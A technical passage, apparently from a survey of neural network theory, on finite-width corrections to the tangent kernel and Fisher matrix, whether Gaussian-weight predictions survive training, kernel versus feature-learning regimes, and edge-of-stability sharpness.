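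The same quantity determines the shape of the distribution. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, restate the result for any set of inputs. For one input, the density of a layer's pre-activations is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{A}{2}\sum_i u_i^2+\frac{B}{8M}\Big(\sum_iu_i^2\Big)^2+O(1/M^2)\Big),$$

where $A$ is $1/q$ plus a correction of order $1/M$, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the layer. The second term represents the dependence between units that their shared variance creates.

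Dunbar and Aaronson use this expansion to study when a random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. For most activation functions, they need a width that grows exponentially with depth, because they want errors that are exponentially small in the depth. To keep the errors discussed here at a fixed size, the width only needs to grow in proportion to the depth.

Another approach lets depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio. Hanin describes "shaped" nonlinearities such as $\sqrt M\tanh(u/\sqrt M)$, which become closer to linear as the network widens, so their combined effect over all the layers stays finite. The overlaps between inputs remain random in this limit and follow a stochastic differential equation with $l/M$ as the time variable.

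### Corrections to the Fisher matrix

Finite-width results for the tangent kernel carry over to $F$. The trace of $F$ is the average of the kernel's diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the output gradients.

For ReLU networks, finite width does not bias these diagonal entries. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, calculated their exact mean over draws of the weights, which does not depend on the hidden widths. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, also proved that the corrections vanish on the diagonal for ReLU and other scale-invariant nonlinearities. They computed the first-order corrections for arbitrary inputs numerically, and the results matched sampled networks from a width of about 20. The formula for the mean eigenvalue of $F$ is therefore right on average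 for ReLU networks, even narrow ones.

Individual networks still vary. Hanin and Nica proved that the ratio of the mean square of a diagonal entry to its squared mean grows like

$$e^{5L/M},$$

up to constant factors. If depth and width grow together, the kernel therefore remains random however large the network is.

The theorem can't be used for a numerical estimate because those constants are unspecified, but we can calculate the variance directly for the running example. The squared gradient is a sum of three layer contributions, each a product of random factors with relative variance $5/M$. Some contributions share factors, and others contain correlated ones. Adding up the variances and covariances gives a relative variance of $58/(9M)\approx0.0064$. For a fixed input, the squared gradient of length 3,000 has a standard deviation of about 8 per cent of its mean over draws of the network.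 With 100 weight layers of the same width, the standard deviation would be about two-thirds of the mean.

None of these papers gives a simple finite-width formula for the largest eigenvalue of $F$. This eigenvalue depends on inner products between gradients for different inputs, and the means of those inner products also have finite-width corrections. It is easier to measure the eigenvalue's spread by sampling the weights several times.

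Finite width also allows the kernel to change during training. Hanin and Nica found that one gradient step on a single input changes its diagonal entry by a relative amount of order

$$\frac{L^2}{M M_0}\,e^{5L/M}$$

per unit of learning rate, where $M_0$ is the input dimension. For the running example the expression is about $10^{-5}$. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* likewise finds that most of the corrections to a trained network's predictions scale with $L/M$.

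### A check for a given depth and width

For a network at the edge of chaos with $n$ hidden layers of width $M$, a quick estimate is that the log of the squared gradient changes by $a_1n/M$ on average between the output and the first hidden layer, with variance $b_1n/M$. The constants are $a_1=-2.5$ and $b_1=5$ for the ReLU, and $a_1=-1.68$ and $b_1=3.99$ for tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$. Treating the log as Gaussian gives the following predictions, where 1 means no change.

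| Network | $n/M$ | Typical squared gradient | Middle half of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example (ReLU, 2 hidden layers, width 1,000) | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.93 to 1.06 |
| ReLU, 100 hidden layers, width 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.48 to 1.25 |
| tanh, 100 hidden layers, width 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.55 to 1.29 |
| tanh, 96 hidden layers, width 64 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.016 to 0.42 |

The last row closely matches the quartiles that Caesar measured. As a rough rule, when $n/M$ is below 0.1, the squared gradient stays within a factor of two of its starting value in most networks.

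Other nonlinearities and variances need a short simulation. Caesar's version is exact for Gaussian weights and doesn't sample a weight matrix, so each layer takes only about $M$ operations.

1. Draw $M$ values $u_j$ from a Gaussian of variance $q^*$ and $M$ values $\eta_j$ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Compute three averages over the layer:
$$Q=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\sum_j\phi(u_j)^2+\sigma_b^2, \quad G=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\sum_j\phi'(u_j)^2\eta_j^2, \quad K=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\sum_j\phi(u_j)\,\phi'(u_j)\,\eta_j .$$
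3. Add $\ln G$ to a running total.
4. Set $r=K/\sqrt{QG}$ and draw the next layer's values as $u_j=\sqrt Q\,z_j$ and $\eta_j=r z_j+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,z_j'$, with fresh standard Gaussians $z_j$ and $z_j'$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once per hidden layer, then run the whole procedure several hundred times.

The infinite-width prediction for the total is $n\ln\chi_1$. If the median total is far below zero, typical gradients vanish. The remedies are a wider network, orthogonal weights or a slightly larger $\sigma_w^2$, though for tanh a larger $\sigma_w^2$ should be paired with a smaller $\sigma_b^2$ to keep the signals from growing. If the median is near zero but the quartiles are far apart, changing the variances will not help much, because the total depends on the random draw of the weights.

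A reader can check $F$ itself by sampling the real network's weights about 20 times, computing the $T$-by-$T$ dual matrix each time, and comparing its trace and largest eigenvalue with the formulas. For the running example, the trace should usually be within 8 per cent of 3,000. If it differs by more than about 25 per cent, the cause is probably a mistake in the code, such as a wrong weight variance, and not finite width.

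## Testing whether trained weights and activations still fit the theory

Training adjusts the weights to the data, and this breaks the step that made the pre-activations Gaussian. For one input with squared loss and error $e=f-y$, a step of gradient descent changes the weights of layer $l$ by

$$\Delta W_{ij}^l = -\eta\, e\,\delta_i^l\,h_j^{l-1}.$$

In the forward recursion, $h^{l-1}$ was fixed and the entries of $W^l$ were independent Gaussians. After a gradient step, each row of $W^l$ also contains a multiple of $h^{l-1}$. When the same input passes through again, this adds a term proportional to $\sum_j (h_j^{l-1})^2$ to each pre-activation. The $M$ terms of this sum are all positive, so it grows like $M$, whereas a sum of $M$ independent terms with mean zero grows like $\sqrt M$. A change $\sqrt M$ times smaller than the weights can therefore affect the activations as much as the weights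 themselves do.

### A Gaussian histogram can hide a large change

Take the second layer of the running example, and let $h$ be the first layer's activations for one chosen input. Add the rank-one matrix

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{3\,r_i h_j}{1000},$$

where each $r_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. This has the same form as a gradient step. Its entries have a typical size of 0.003, against 0.045 for the original weights.

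| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the weights | 0.0447 | 0.0448 |
| Excess kurtosis of the weights | 0 | 0.00006 |
| Largest singular value of the matrix | 2.83 | 3.67 |
| Pre-activation variance for the chosen input | 2 | 11 |
| Excess kurtosis of those pre-activations | 0 | −1.34 |

With a million weights, the sampling error of the kurtosis is about 0.005, so a histogram of the weights can't show the change. But the pre-activations for the chosen input now form two humps, around $3$ and $-3$. The pre-activations for other inputs change too, because their first-layer activations overlap with $h$. The correlation between two unrelated inputs at this layer rises from 0.32 to 0.53.

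*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) reports skewness of 0 and kurtosis near 3 for the weights of several large models, and concludes that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The measurements support this for individual weights, but the forward recursion also requires the weights to be independent of each other and of the activations they multiply, which can't be tested with a histogram.

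### The kernel regime

The best case for using the formulas after training is that a very wide network can fit its data with changes far smaller than the one above. In the running example, the output gradient for one input has a squared length of 3,000, so a gradient step changes that output by $3000\,\eta e$ in size. Changing the output by 1 requires $\eta e = 1/3000$. The same step shifts each second-layer pre-activation by

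$$\eta e\,\delta_i \sum_j h_j^2 = \frac{1000}{3000}\,\delta_i ,$$

which is typically about 0.01, because $\delta_i$ is about 0.03. The pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the shift hardly matters. Changing all 100 outputs by 1, some up and some down, takes shifts of about 0.03.

These shifts shrink like $1/\sqrt M$ because each $\delta_i$ does. The output still changes by 1 because the small changes in a thousand units all push it in the same direction. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden activations and the tangent kernel stay constant during training, so the order parameters computed at the start remain correct throughout. Huang and Deng compare this to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a push without reorganising.

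A wide network trained with small steps on a modest dataset can come close to this limit. The limit poorly describes networks that perform well because they learn new internal representations. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes that finite-width networks have outperformed their tangent kernels.

### Width alone does not decide the regime

A network with one hidden layer of width $M$ computes $f(x)=M^{-s}\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$, and its parameters start at a size that does not depend on $M$. If every unit's parameters move a distance $d$ in a direction that improves the fit, the output changes by about $M^{1-s}d$. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires $d$ of order $1/\sqrt M$ when $s=\frac12$, but of order 1 at any width when $s=1$, so in the second case the hidden units must change substantially before the network can fit anything.

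*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) uses an adjustable constant $\gamma_0$ to connect the kernel regime with feature learning. It divides the network's output by $\gamma_0M$ and raises the learning rate to match. As $\gamma_0$ tends to zero, the network enters the kernel regime. At any fixed positive $\gamma_0$, its pre-activations keep changing during training even at infinite width.

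The choice of regime can decide whether a network learns a task. In modular addition, the network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. *Mean field sequence* (Vaintrob and Greenspan, 2026) reports that fixed-kernel methods only memorise the training pairs, at least in the settings studied so far.

A short calculation shows why this happens with the usual encoding, in which each number is a vector with a single 1. A fully connected network's infinite-width kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs. It therefore takes three values, according to whether two pairs share both numbers, one number or none. For a pair outside the training set, the score of each possible answer must then have the form

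$$\text{constant} + (\text{a term for } a) + (\text{a term for } b).$$

Suppose the training set contains every pair except $(a,b)$. The correct answer to $(a,b)$ never occurs in a training pair that starts with $a$ or ends with $b$, while every other answer occurs in both kinds of pair. Kernel regression therefore gives the correct answer the lowest score. More data of this kind cannot correct the error, but a kernel that changes during training can.

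Vaintrob and Greenspan add that fixed-kernel methods need exponentially many examples to learn some multi-step functions that gradient descent is known to learn. They say finite-width corrections help only where the fixed kernel already performs well. They also describe a theory by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel of a network with one hidden layer trained on modular addition. The theory predicts the distribution of the trained weights and the fraction of the data at which the network switches from memorising to using the general rule. The network is trained by sampling from a Bayesian posterior, so the result may not hold for ordinary gradient descent.

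### One network, several mechanisms

Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that a real network is in neither the kernel regime nor the feature-learning regime. Both regimes are infinite-width limits, and the theorems that place a network in one of them require far greater widths, relative to the amount of training data, than any used in practice. But some of what a real network does may closely resemble one limit or the other. For example, they describe recognising handwritten digits as kernel-like and say that the feature-learning limit explains the mechanism for modular addition.

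This view fits the evidence better than a single label for the whole network. But it is easy to misuse, because anyone can assign a mechanism after the fact to whichever limit fits. A fair test sets the criterion in advance, such as whether regression with the initial tangent kernel reproduces the particular behaviour being explained on new inputs.

In one experiment, they trained a wide network with two inputs and one hidden layer, then plotted each hidden unit's two incoming weights as a point. The points formed a clover-leaf, clearly not a Gaussian cloud. Next, they trained 2,048 new units one at a time, each reacting only to the fixed output of the trained network. The new units' weights formed the same clover-leaf. The original units had therefore remained nearly independent of each other given the network's overall output, even though their weights were no longer Gaussian.

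### Theories in which the kernel adapts

Adaptive theories keep the layer-wide averages of signal-propagation theory but let the training targets influence them. In *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning*, Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021) study gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. They argue that in a wide network the layers affect each other only through the overlaps of pre-activations and activations, and that the pre-activations stay nearly Gaussian, with only the covariance between inputs changing.

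Their equations are simplest when the last hidden layer is linear. Let $K_0$ be the output kernel that the layer below would give without any influence from the targets, $K$ the kernel after training, and $s^2$ the noise variance. Then

$$f = K(K+s^2I)^{-1}y, \qquad K^{-1} = K_0^{-1}-\frac1M\Big(rr^{\top}-(K+s^2I)^{-1}\Big), \qquad r=\frac{y-f}{s^2}.$$

The first equation is ordinary kernel regression, with $K$ in place of a fixed kernel. In the second, the term $rr^{\top}$ enlarges the kernel in the direction of the remaining training errors, which makes those errors easier to correct. The other term has the opposite effect. If the targets were a random draw from the distribution that $K$ describes, plus noise, the two terms would cancel on average. The kernel therefore changes only to the extent that the targets differ from a typical draw.

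The size of the change to the kernel depends on a quantity proportional to $T^2$ times the mean squared training error, divided by $M$. With enough data, this quantity can be of order 1 even at large $M$. Seroussi and colleagues treat it exactly and expand only in $1/M$, so their theory can describe large changes to the kernel while keeping the Gaussian shape.

For the trained weights to have a Gaussian shape, the kernel must have many large eigenvalues, which generally requires many high-dimensional inputs. The clover-leaf network had only two input dimensions, so its weights could easily be non-Gaussian. For the ReLU, the theory must also account for the mean of each layer's pre-activations.

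Lauditi and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. In their infinite-width limit, the pre-activations $u$ of one unit across the training inputs have a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,u^{\top}\Phi^{-1}u-\tfrac12\,\phi(u)^{\top}\hat\Phi\,\phi(u)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ comes from the layer below and $\hat\Phi$ carries the influence of the targets. As $\gamma_0$ tends to zero, $\hat\Phi$ vanishes and the Gaussian returns. In a linear network the density stays Gaussian but has a new covariance. With a ReLU, the second term acts only on the positive part of $u$, so the shape changes as well.

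They tested a related theory, for training without noise, on a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, using 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Regression with the adapted kernel closely matched the network's predictions on new images only when the network was trained with weight decay. On benchmark datasets, their adaptive kernels had lower test loss than fixed ones.

*Lecture notes* (2026) credits Seroussi and colleagues with pioneering this kernel-adaptation approach and traces a simpler kernel-scaling approach to Li and Sompolinsky. According to Lauditi and colleagues, kernel-scaling theories leave the average prediction the same as in the kernel regime and change only its variance. Such a theory could not explain how a network learns modular addition.

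All the adaptive theories require more computation than the Gaussian formulas. The initial kernel follows from the architecture and the inputs, but an adapted kernel also depends on the targets and the training method, so it must be solved for again for each task, often by sampling.

### What trained weights look like

Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, tested whether trained weights are independent Gaussians. They trained 1,000 networks on MNIST from Gaussian starting weights and 1,000 from uniform ones. Each network had three hidden layers of 10 units and no biases, and reached about 89 or 90 per cent accuracy. For each of the three 10-by-10 weight matrices, they computed thirteen quantities, each a sum of weights or of products of two weights, and averaged them over the 1,000 networks in each group.

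Before training, the averages in the Gaussian group were about one standard error from the values for independent weights, as expected. After training, they were 64 standard errors away on average. With 1,000 networks, even a small effect can be many standard errors, but this one was also large in absolute size. The mean squared weight was 0.10 in each matrix before training and 0.14, 0.19 and 0.27 in successive matrices afterward. The mean weight in the last matrix also shifted from zero to about $-0.06$.

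Hirst and Ramgoolam then fitted a Gaussian model with thirteen parameters, which allows a non-zero mean and correlations between weights. They used it to predict 39 averages of products of three or four weights. After training, every prediction was well within one standard deviation of the measured value, so they judged the model a good fit.

This second test is much more lenient than the first. It measures gaps in units of the standard deviation across networks, which is 32 times the standard error of an average over 1,000 networks. In these units, the independent model's average gap would be about 2, so the correlated model still does better. But a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, which counts as a good fit here, is about nine standard errors.

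Thirteen parameters are also more than necessary to describe the matrices between hidden layers. Training treats all units of a hidden layer alike, so relabelling the rows or the columns separately does not change the distribution over networks. This leaves five free parameters: the mean, the variance, and three correlations, one each for pairs of weights that share a row, share a column, or share neither. The fitted values for the first two matrices roughly follow this pattern.

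Hirst and Ramgoolam trained networks whose central matrix had a width of 10, 40, 160 or 640. At the two larger widths, the average of the squared sum of all the weights deviated most from the independent model. The correlated model also became less accurate as width increased, mainly because it mispredicted the sums of the cubes and fourth powers of individual weights. Hirst and Ramgoolam suggest adding terms for these quantities.

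A nonzero mean shared by all the weights has a larger effect in a wider layer. In the running example, adding 0.003 to every second-layer weight would add about 1.7 to every pre-activation, because the layer receives 1,000 activations with a mean of 0.564. This is another rank-one change that would barely alter the histogram of weights.

The optimiser probably explains why the trend with width appears to contradict the kernel regime, in which wider networks change less. Hirst and Ramgoolam used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 at every width, and Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. That step is 3 per cent of a typical starting weight at width 10, but 25 per cent at width 640. Their experiment shows how this common setup affects wide layers, but it does not test the kernel regime, which would require the learning rate to fall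 as the width grows.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty on squared weights, kept the later matrices closer to the independent model. The correlated model fitted slightly worse overall, but its errors for the sums of cubes and fourth powers grew considerably, and some exceeded one standard deviation.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

Older work studies the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ rather than the individual weights. If the weights are independent, these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Trained matrices often have a few eigenvalues far outside the range the law predicts, or a long tail. Hirst and Ramgoolam cite studies that treat such spectra as indicators of a network's capacity and ability to generalise.

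Gaussian weights can produce a heavy-tailed spectrum if they are correlated. If the rows of $W$ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ follow a power law, then the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ will also have a long tail, even though each weight is exactly Gaussian. Seroussi and colleagues made this point in 2021 about their own theory, in which the trained first-layer weights are Gaussian but correlated and can produce spectra similar to those reported.

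The distinction determines whether the infinite-variance theories of random networks apply after training. If individual weights had infinite variance, the sample kurtosis of a weight matrix would grow in proportion to its number of entries and be enormous in a large model. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* found values near 3. Long spectral tails in trained networks are therefore much better evidence of correlated weights than of the $\alpha$-stable limits.

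### Activations in trained language models

*Sliding Networks* (Zhou and Bordelon, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurements of activations. Zhou and Bordelon trained a GPT-2-sized transformer, with 124 million parameters and 12 blocks, and measured how activations are distributed across units for single tokens. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers that runs through the whole network. Inside each block, 3,072 hidden units apply GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The table gives the median excess kurtosis in the first block, taken over two positions in each of eight texts.

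| | At the start | After 4,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations of the hidden units | 0.03 | 54.8 |
| Activations of the hidden units | 3.1 | 138 |
| Output that the hidden units add to the stream | 0.004 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | −0.12 |

The trained pre-activations in this block are far from Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis of 55. A distribution in which one unit in 60 carried almost all the variation would have roughly that value. Most other blocks are much closer to Gaussian, and the median excess kurtosis across all 12 is 0.51. The residual stream stays Gaussian because each of its coordinates sums contributions from thousands of hidden units.

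The optimiser also affects whether the residual stream stays Gaussian. This network was trained with Muon, which adjusts the singular values of each update matrix and so favours no coordinate of the stream. Zhou and Bordelon derive that the stream stays Gaussian in their large-network limit under Muon and SGD. It generally does not under Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately.

Activations can have a Gaussian shape and still differ in size from the theory's prediction. The root mean square of the final residual stream grew from 0.72 to 22 during training. The random-network formula for residual connections also fails after training, because it assumes that contributions from different blocks are uncorrelated, so that their squares add. In a second network, trained with AdamW, the squared contributions summed to 0.081 at the start and the cross terms were close to zero. After 15,000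 updates, the squares summed to 7.8 and the cross terms added another 1.9, mostly from neighbouring blocks. When Zhou and Bordelon combined the blocks in pairs, the remaining cross terms were slightly negative.

Other measurements of the residual stream give broadly similar results. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that hidden states in several language models are roughly Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work in which the states inside the attention and feed-forward layers look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) reports a median excess kurtosis of up to 0.55 for single coordinates.

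The same paper finds that most of the variation in the hidden states lies along about 43 to 182 directions (their effective rank), although the vectors have 2,880 or 4,096 components. Nearly Gaussian coordinates can therefore be strongly correlated. Training may not be the only cause of the low rank, because real text is highly structured, and a network with random weights might also give a low rank on the same text.

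*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that the activations of single GPT-2 neurons are close to normal over inputs that share a concept. This does not test the theory's basic prediction, which concerns many units and one input. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports nearly Gaussian distributions in the shallow layers of Qwen3-4B and heavier tails in deeper layers, the reverse of the pattern in Zhou and Bordelon's first block. But its plot shows what it calls logit weights, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

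### Tests for a trained network

The following tests go from the most general to the most specific. They all need a fixed set of inputs, and the first and last also need a copy of the initial weights. It is also useful to have a copy of the trained weights in which the entries of each matrix are randomly shuffled. Shuffling keeps each matrix's histogram exactly but destroys nearly all other structure.

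1. **Movement of the hidden units.** For each layer, compare the pre-activations before and after training on the same inputs. If they have changed by only a few per cent, the network is close to the kernel regime for these inputs and the original formulas should still work. A larger change means that the network has learned new features or rescaled its old ones, and the next tests help to tell which.

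2. **Mean, variance and kurtosis of the weights.** If only the variance has changed, put the measured value into the recursions. If the mean is not zero, multiply it by the sum of the incoming activations to see how much it adds to each pre-activation. A very large kurtosis means that a few weights may dominate the sums, so the central limit theorem is unreliable.

3. **Singular values.** Compare each trained matrix with its shuffled copy. A few larger values in the trained matrix indicate a low-rank change like the one in the example. A difference across the whole range indicates widespread correlations between weights.

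4. **Size of the pre-activations.** Take the vector that actually enters a layer, and multiply its mean square by the number of inputs to each unit and by the measured mean squared weight. Add the mean squared bias. For independent weights with mean zero, the result should match the mean squared pre-activation to within about 10 per cent at width 1,000. If the trained layer fails and its shuffled copy passes, the weights have aligned with the activations. In the rank-one example, shuffling would bring the variance back from 11 to about 2.

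5. **Shape of the pre-activations.** Use one input and all the units of a layer. At width 1,000, the sampling error of the excess kurtosis is about 0.15. If the shape is Gaussian but the size is wrong, the Gaussian integrals remain usable with the measured variance. If the shape is wrong, as in Zhou and Bordelon's first block, replace the integrals with averages over the measured pre-activations.

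6. **Overlap between inputs.** Measure the correlation of two inputs before and after a layer and compare it with the overlap map. A network can pass the two previous tests and fail this one, because training can pull some inputs together and push others apart without changing their sizes. The random-network value of $\kappa_2$ then no longer applies, and a full matrix of overlaps has to replace it.

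7. **Regression with the initial kernel.** Choose one behaviour, such as adding numbers or recognising a digit, and predict the network's answers on new inputs from its initial tangent kernel. Success suggests that this behaviour needs no feature learning, even if the network failed earlier tests. If the kernel fits the training examples but gets new ones wrong while the network gets them right, the behaviour depends on features that the network learned, and an adaptive theory is the better starting point.

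## Testing whether the Fisher matrix predictions survive training

The Gaussian-weight formulas give four main predictions about $F$ in a wide network: nearly all eigenvalues are close to zero, there is about one outlier per output, the largest eigenvalue is proportional to width, and that eigenvalue stays fixed during training in the kernel regime. Training can make any one of these predictions fail while the others still hold.

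### A test in the kernel regime

The last prediction held in the training runs by Karakida and colleagues mentioned earlier. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ stayed constant, while that of the softmax matrix $F_{\text{soft}}$ fell towards zero. They used gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss to train five networks with $L=3$, width 2,000 and two outputs. The data were 100 Gaussian inputs labelled by a teacher network of the same shape, and the initial variances were $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$.

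The fall comes from the softmax factor, which for two classes is $g_1g_2$, the product of the class probabilities. For ReLU units of this width, the formulas put the largest eigenvalue of $F$ at about 1,418. If the network were equally confident on every input, the largest eigenvalue of $F_{\text{soft}}$ would be:

| Probability of the favoured class | $g_1g_2$ | Largest eigenvalue of $F_{\text{soft}}$ |
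|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 709 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 255 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 28 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.8 |

Karakida and colleagues also put the current probabilities into their theoretical bounds at each step, and the bounds followed the measured decline well. The random-weight theory can therefore describe an eigenvalue that changes during training, as long as only the probabilities change. But this was an easy case for the theory, because the networks had about eight million weights and only 200 output values to fit, so they could fit them without much change in their gradients.

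### The Hessian away from a perfect fit

Most measurements on trained networks are of the Hessian $H$, which equals $F$ plus a term containing the residuals. In a ReLU network, the output is piecewise linear in any single weight, so its second derivative in that weight is zero except at the kinks. The residual term therefore has zeros on its diagonal, and $H$ and $F$ have the same trace whatever the targets are.

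Their individual eigenvalues can still differ. The two-parameter network $f(x)=vwx$ with $w=1$ and $v=2$ shows this.

| Targets | Eigenvalues of $F$ | Eigenvalues of $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y=2x$ (perfect fit) | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| $y=4x$ | 5 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| $y=0$ | 5 and 0 | 6.8 and −1.8 |

The largest Hessian eigenvalue is less sensitive to the residuals in wider networks. In the running example, the matrix of second derivatives of one output has eigenvalues of order $\sqrt M$, a few tens at most, while the largest eigenvalue of $F$ is 709. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is $F$ or $F_{\text{soft}}$ depending on the loss, closely followed that of the Hessian in their classification runs. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is therefore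 good evidence about $F$, but the small and negative ones are not, since $F$ has no negative eigenvalues.

### Curvature that rises to 2/η

Cohen and colleagues call the largest Hessian eigenvalue the sharpness. In their main experiment, they trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent. With squared loss and a very small learning rate of $2/600$, the sharpness rose almost continuously until the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

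At a learning rate of 0.01, the stability threshold $2/\eta$ is 200. Once the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the leading eigenvector with growing amplitude, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Standard theory for a quadratic loss predicts divergence at this point, but the loss kept falling unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This is called the edge of stability (unrelated to the edge of chaos). When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from $2/200$ to $2/300$ partway through a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300. With momentum $\mu$, it levelled off at $2(1+\mu)/\eta$, the same limit that the Gaussian analysis uses.

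In a VGG network (a deep convolutional network for images) with batch normalisation, sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were small enough to avoid instability. Training took 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, whereas a rate that stayed below the threshold throughout would have needed at least 16,622.

The assumption that the gradients stay as they were at the Gaussian draw is the one that fails. Cohen and colleagues checked this with cross-entropy loss, where the sharpness falls near the end of training because the softmax factor shrinks. The largest eigenvalue of $JJ^{\top}/T$, which excludes that factor, kept rising. So $F$ grew in their networks but stayed constant in those of Karakida and colleagues, while the softmax effect appeared in both.

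The two results are compatible. Both sets of networks had three weight layers, but Cohen and colleagues' network was trained to fit 50,000 output values with 200 units per layer, while Karakida and colleagues' were trained to fit 200 values with 2,000 units per layer. In further runs, Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening as width increased from 32 to 1,024, and more sharpening with deeper networks and larger datasets.

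Larger weights could account for part of the increase. Multiplying every weight of the running example by $s$ multiplies $F$ by $s^4$, so a 19 per cent increase in the weights doubles every eigenvalue. Putting the measured weight variances into the recursions shows how much of the increase comes from the size of the weights alone. The rest must come from dependence among the weights or between the weights and the data.

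### Why training does not diverge

Damian and colleagues explained the survival of training at the threshold in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). Let $a$ be the displacement along the leading eigenvector and $S$ the sharpness. The loss then contains the term $\frac12Sa^2$. Since $S$ itself depends on the weights, the gradient of this term includes $\frac12a^2\nabla S$, and a gradient step lowers $S$ by about

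$$\tfrac12\,\eta\,a^2\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2 .$$

A small oscillation has almost no effect on the sharpness. Once the oscillation is large enough, it pushes the sharpness back below the threshold and then dies down.

The two-parameter network shows the same mechanism. Suppose training starts at $w=1$ and $v=2$, with targets $y=1.9x$ and a learning rate of 0.45, which puts the threshold at 4.44. The non-zero eigenvalue of $F$ starts at $v^2+w^2=5$, above the threshold, so training is unstable at first. The error $vw-1.9$ changes sign at every step, and its size grows from 0.1 to 0.46 over 13 steps. But each step also multiplies $v^2-w^2$ by $1-\eta^2(vw-1.9)^2$, so large errors make the two weights more equal. The oscillation then fades, and the weights settle near $w=1.09$ and $v=1.74$, where the fit is perfect and the eigenvalue is 4.2. Nothing in this network pushes the eigenvalue back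 up, but in a deep network progressive sharpening does, which keeps the sharpness near the threshold.

It is less clear why sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) concludes that it rises only if the level at which it would settle is above its initial value and the effective learning rate is low enough to allow the rise. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain starting weights and learning rates of at least 0.9, sharpness increases at every step until it passes $2/\eta$. In that model, the set of active units stays fixed and the classifier's margins move towards zero, which raises the logistic version of $g_1g_2$. The gradients don't change, so $F$ for squared loss would not rise. This cause differs from the one in Cohen and colleagues' networks, so the proof does not explain why sharpness rises there.

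*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) instead addresses the value of the threshold. It sums the changes in loss along the discrete training path and finds that they force a localised Hessian eigenvalue towards $2/\eta$.

### What remains of the width prediction

If sharpness ends near $2/\eta$, its final value depends on the learning rate and not directly on the width, so networks of different widths trained at the same rate can all finish with the same largest eigenvalue. If the learning rate is set in proportion to $1/M$, as the Gaussian analysis recommends, then $2/\eta$ grows in proportion to $M$. The final sharpness would then appear to confirm the width prediction, even though the learning rate had determined the result. A fair test needs a learning rate small enough that sharpness stays below $2/\eta$ in every network.

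The initial eigenvalue is still useful for choosing a learning rate. Cohen and colleagues compared a fixed rate of $1/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the initial sharpness, with a rate that they reset at every step to one over the current sharpness. The fixed rate trained much faster, although it often raised the loss temporarily.

### Mini-batches

Small batches lower the limit on sharpness. Suppose that a network with one output fits its data perfectly, that the weights are displaced by $\Delta$ from the fit, and that training uses one random input per step. If every output gradient has squared length $G$, the expected squared displacement after a step is

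$$\mathbb E\lVert\Delta'\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2-\eta\,(2-\eta G)\,\Delta^{\top}F\Delta .$$

It shrinks only if $\eta<2/G$, where $G$ is the trace of $F$. In the running example, the limit is $2/3000\approx0.0007$, a quarter of the full-batch value of 0.0028. With one input per step, the limit depends on $\kappa_1$ but not on $\kappa_2$.

This is consistent with the lower sharpness that Huang and Deng describe as typical of mini-batch training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) examines the gap below $2/\eta$ in 172 runs, most of them on Cohen and colleagues' tanh network. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), stability depends on the distribution of curvature over mini-batches, so the full-batch Hessian alone cannot determine it.

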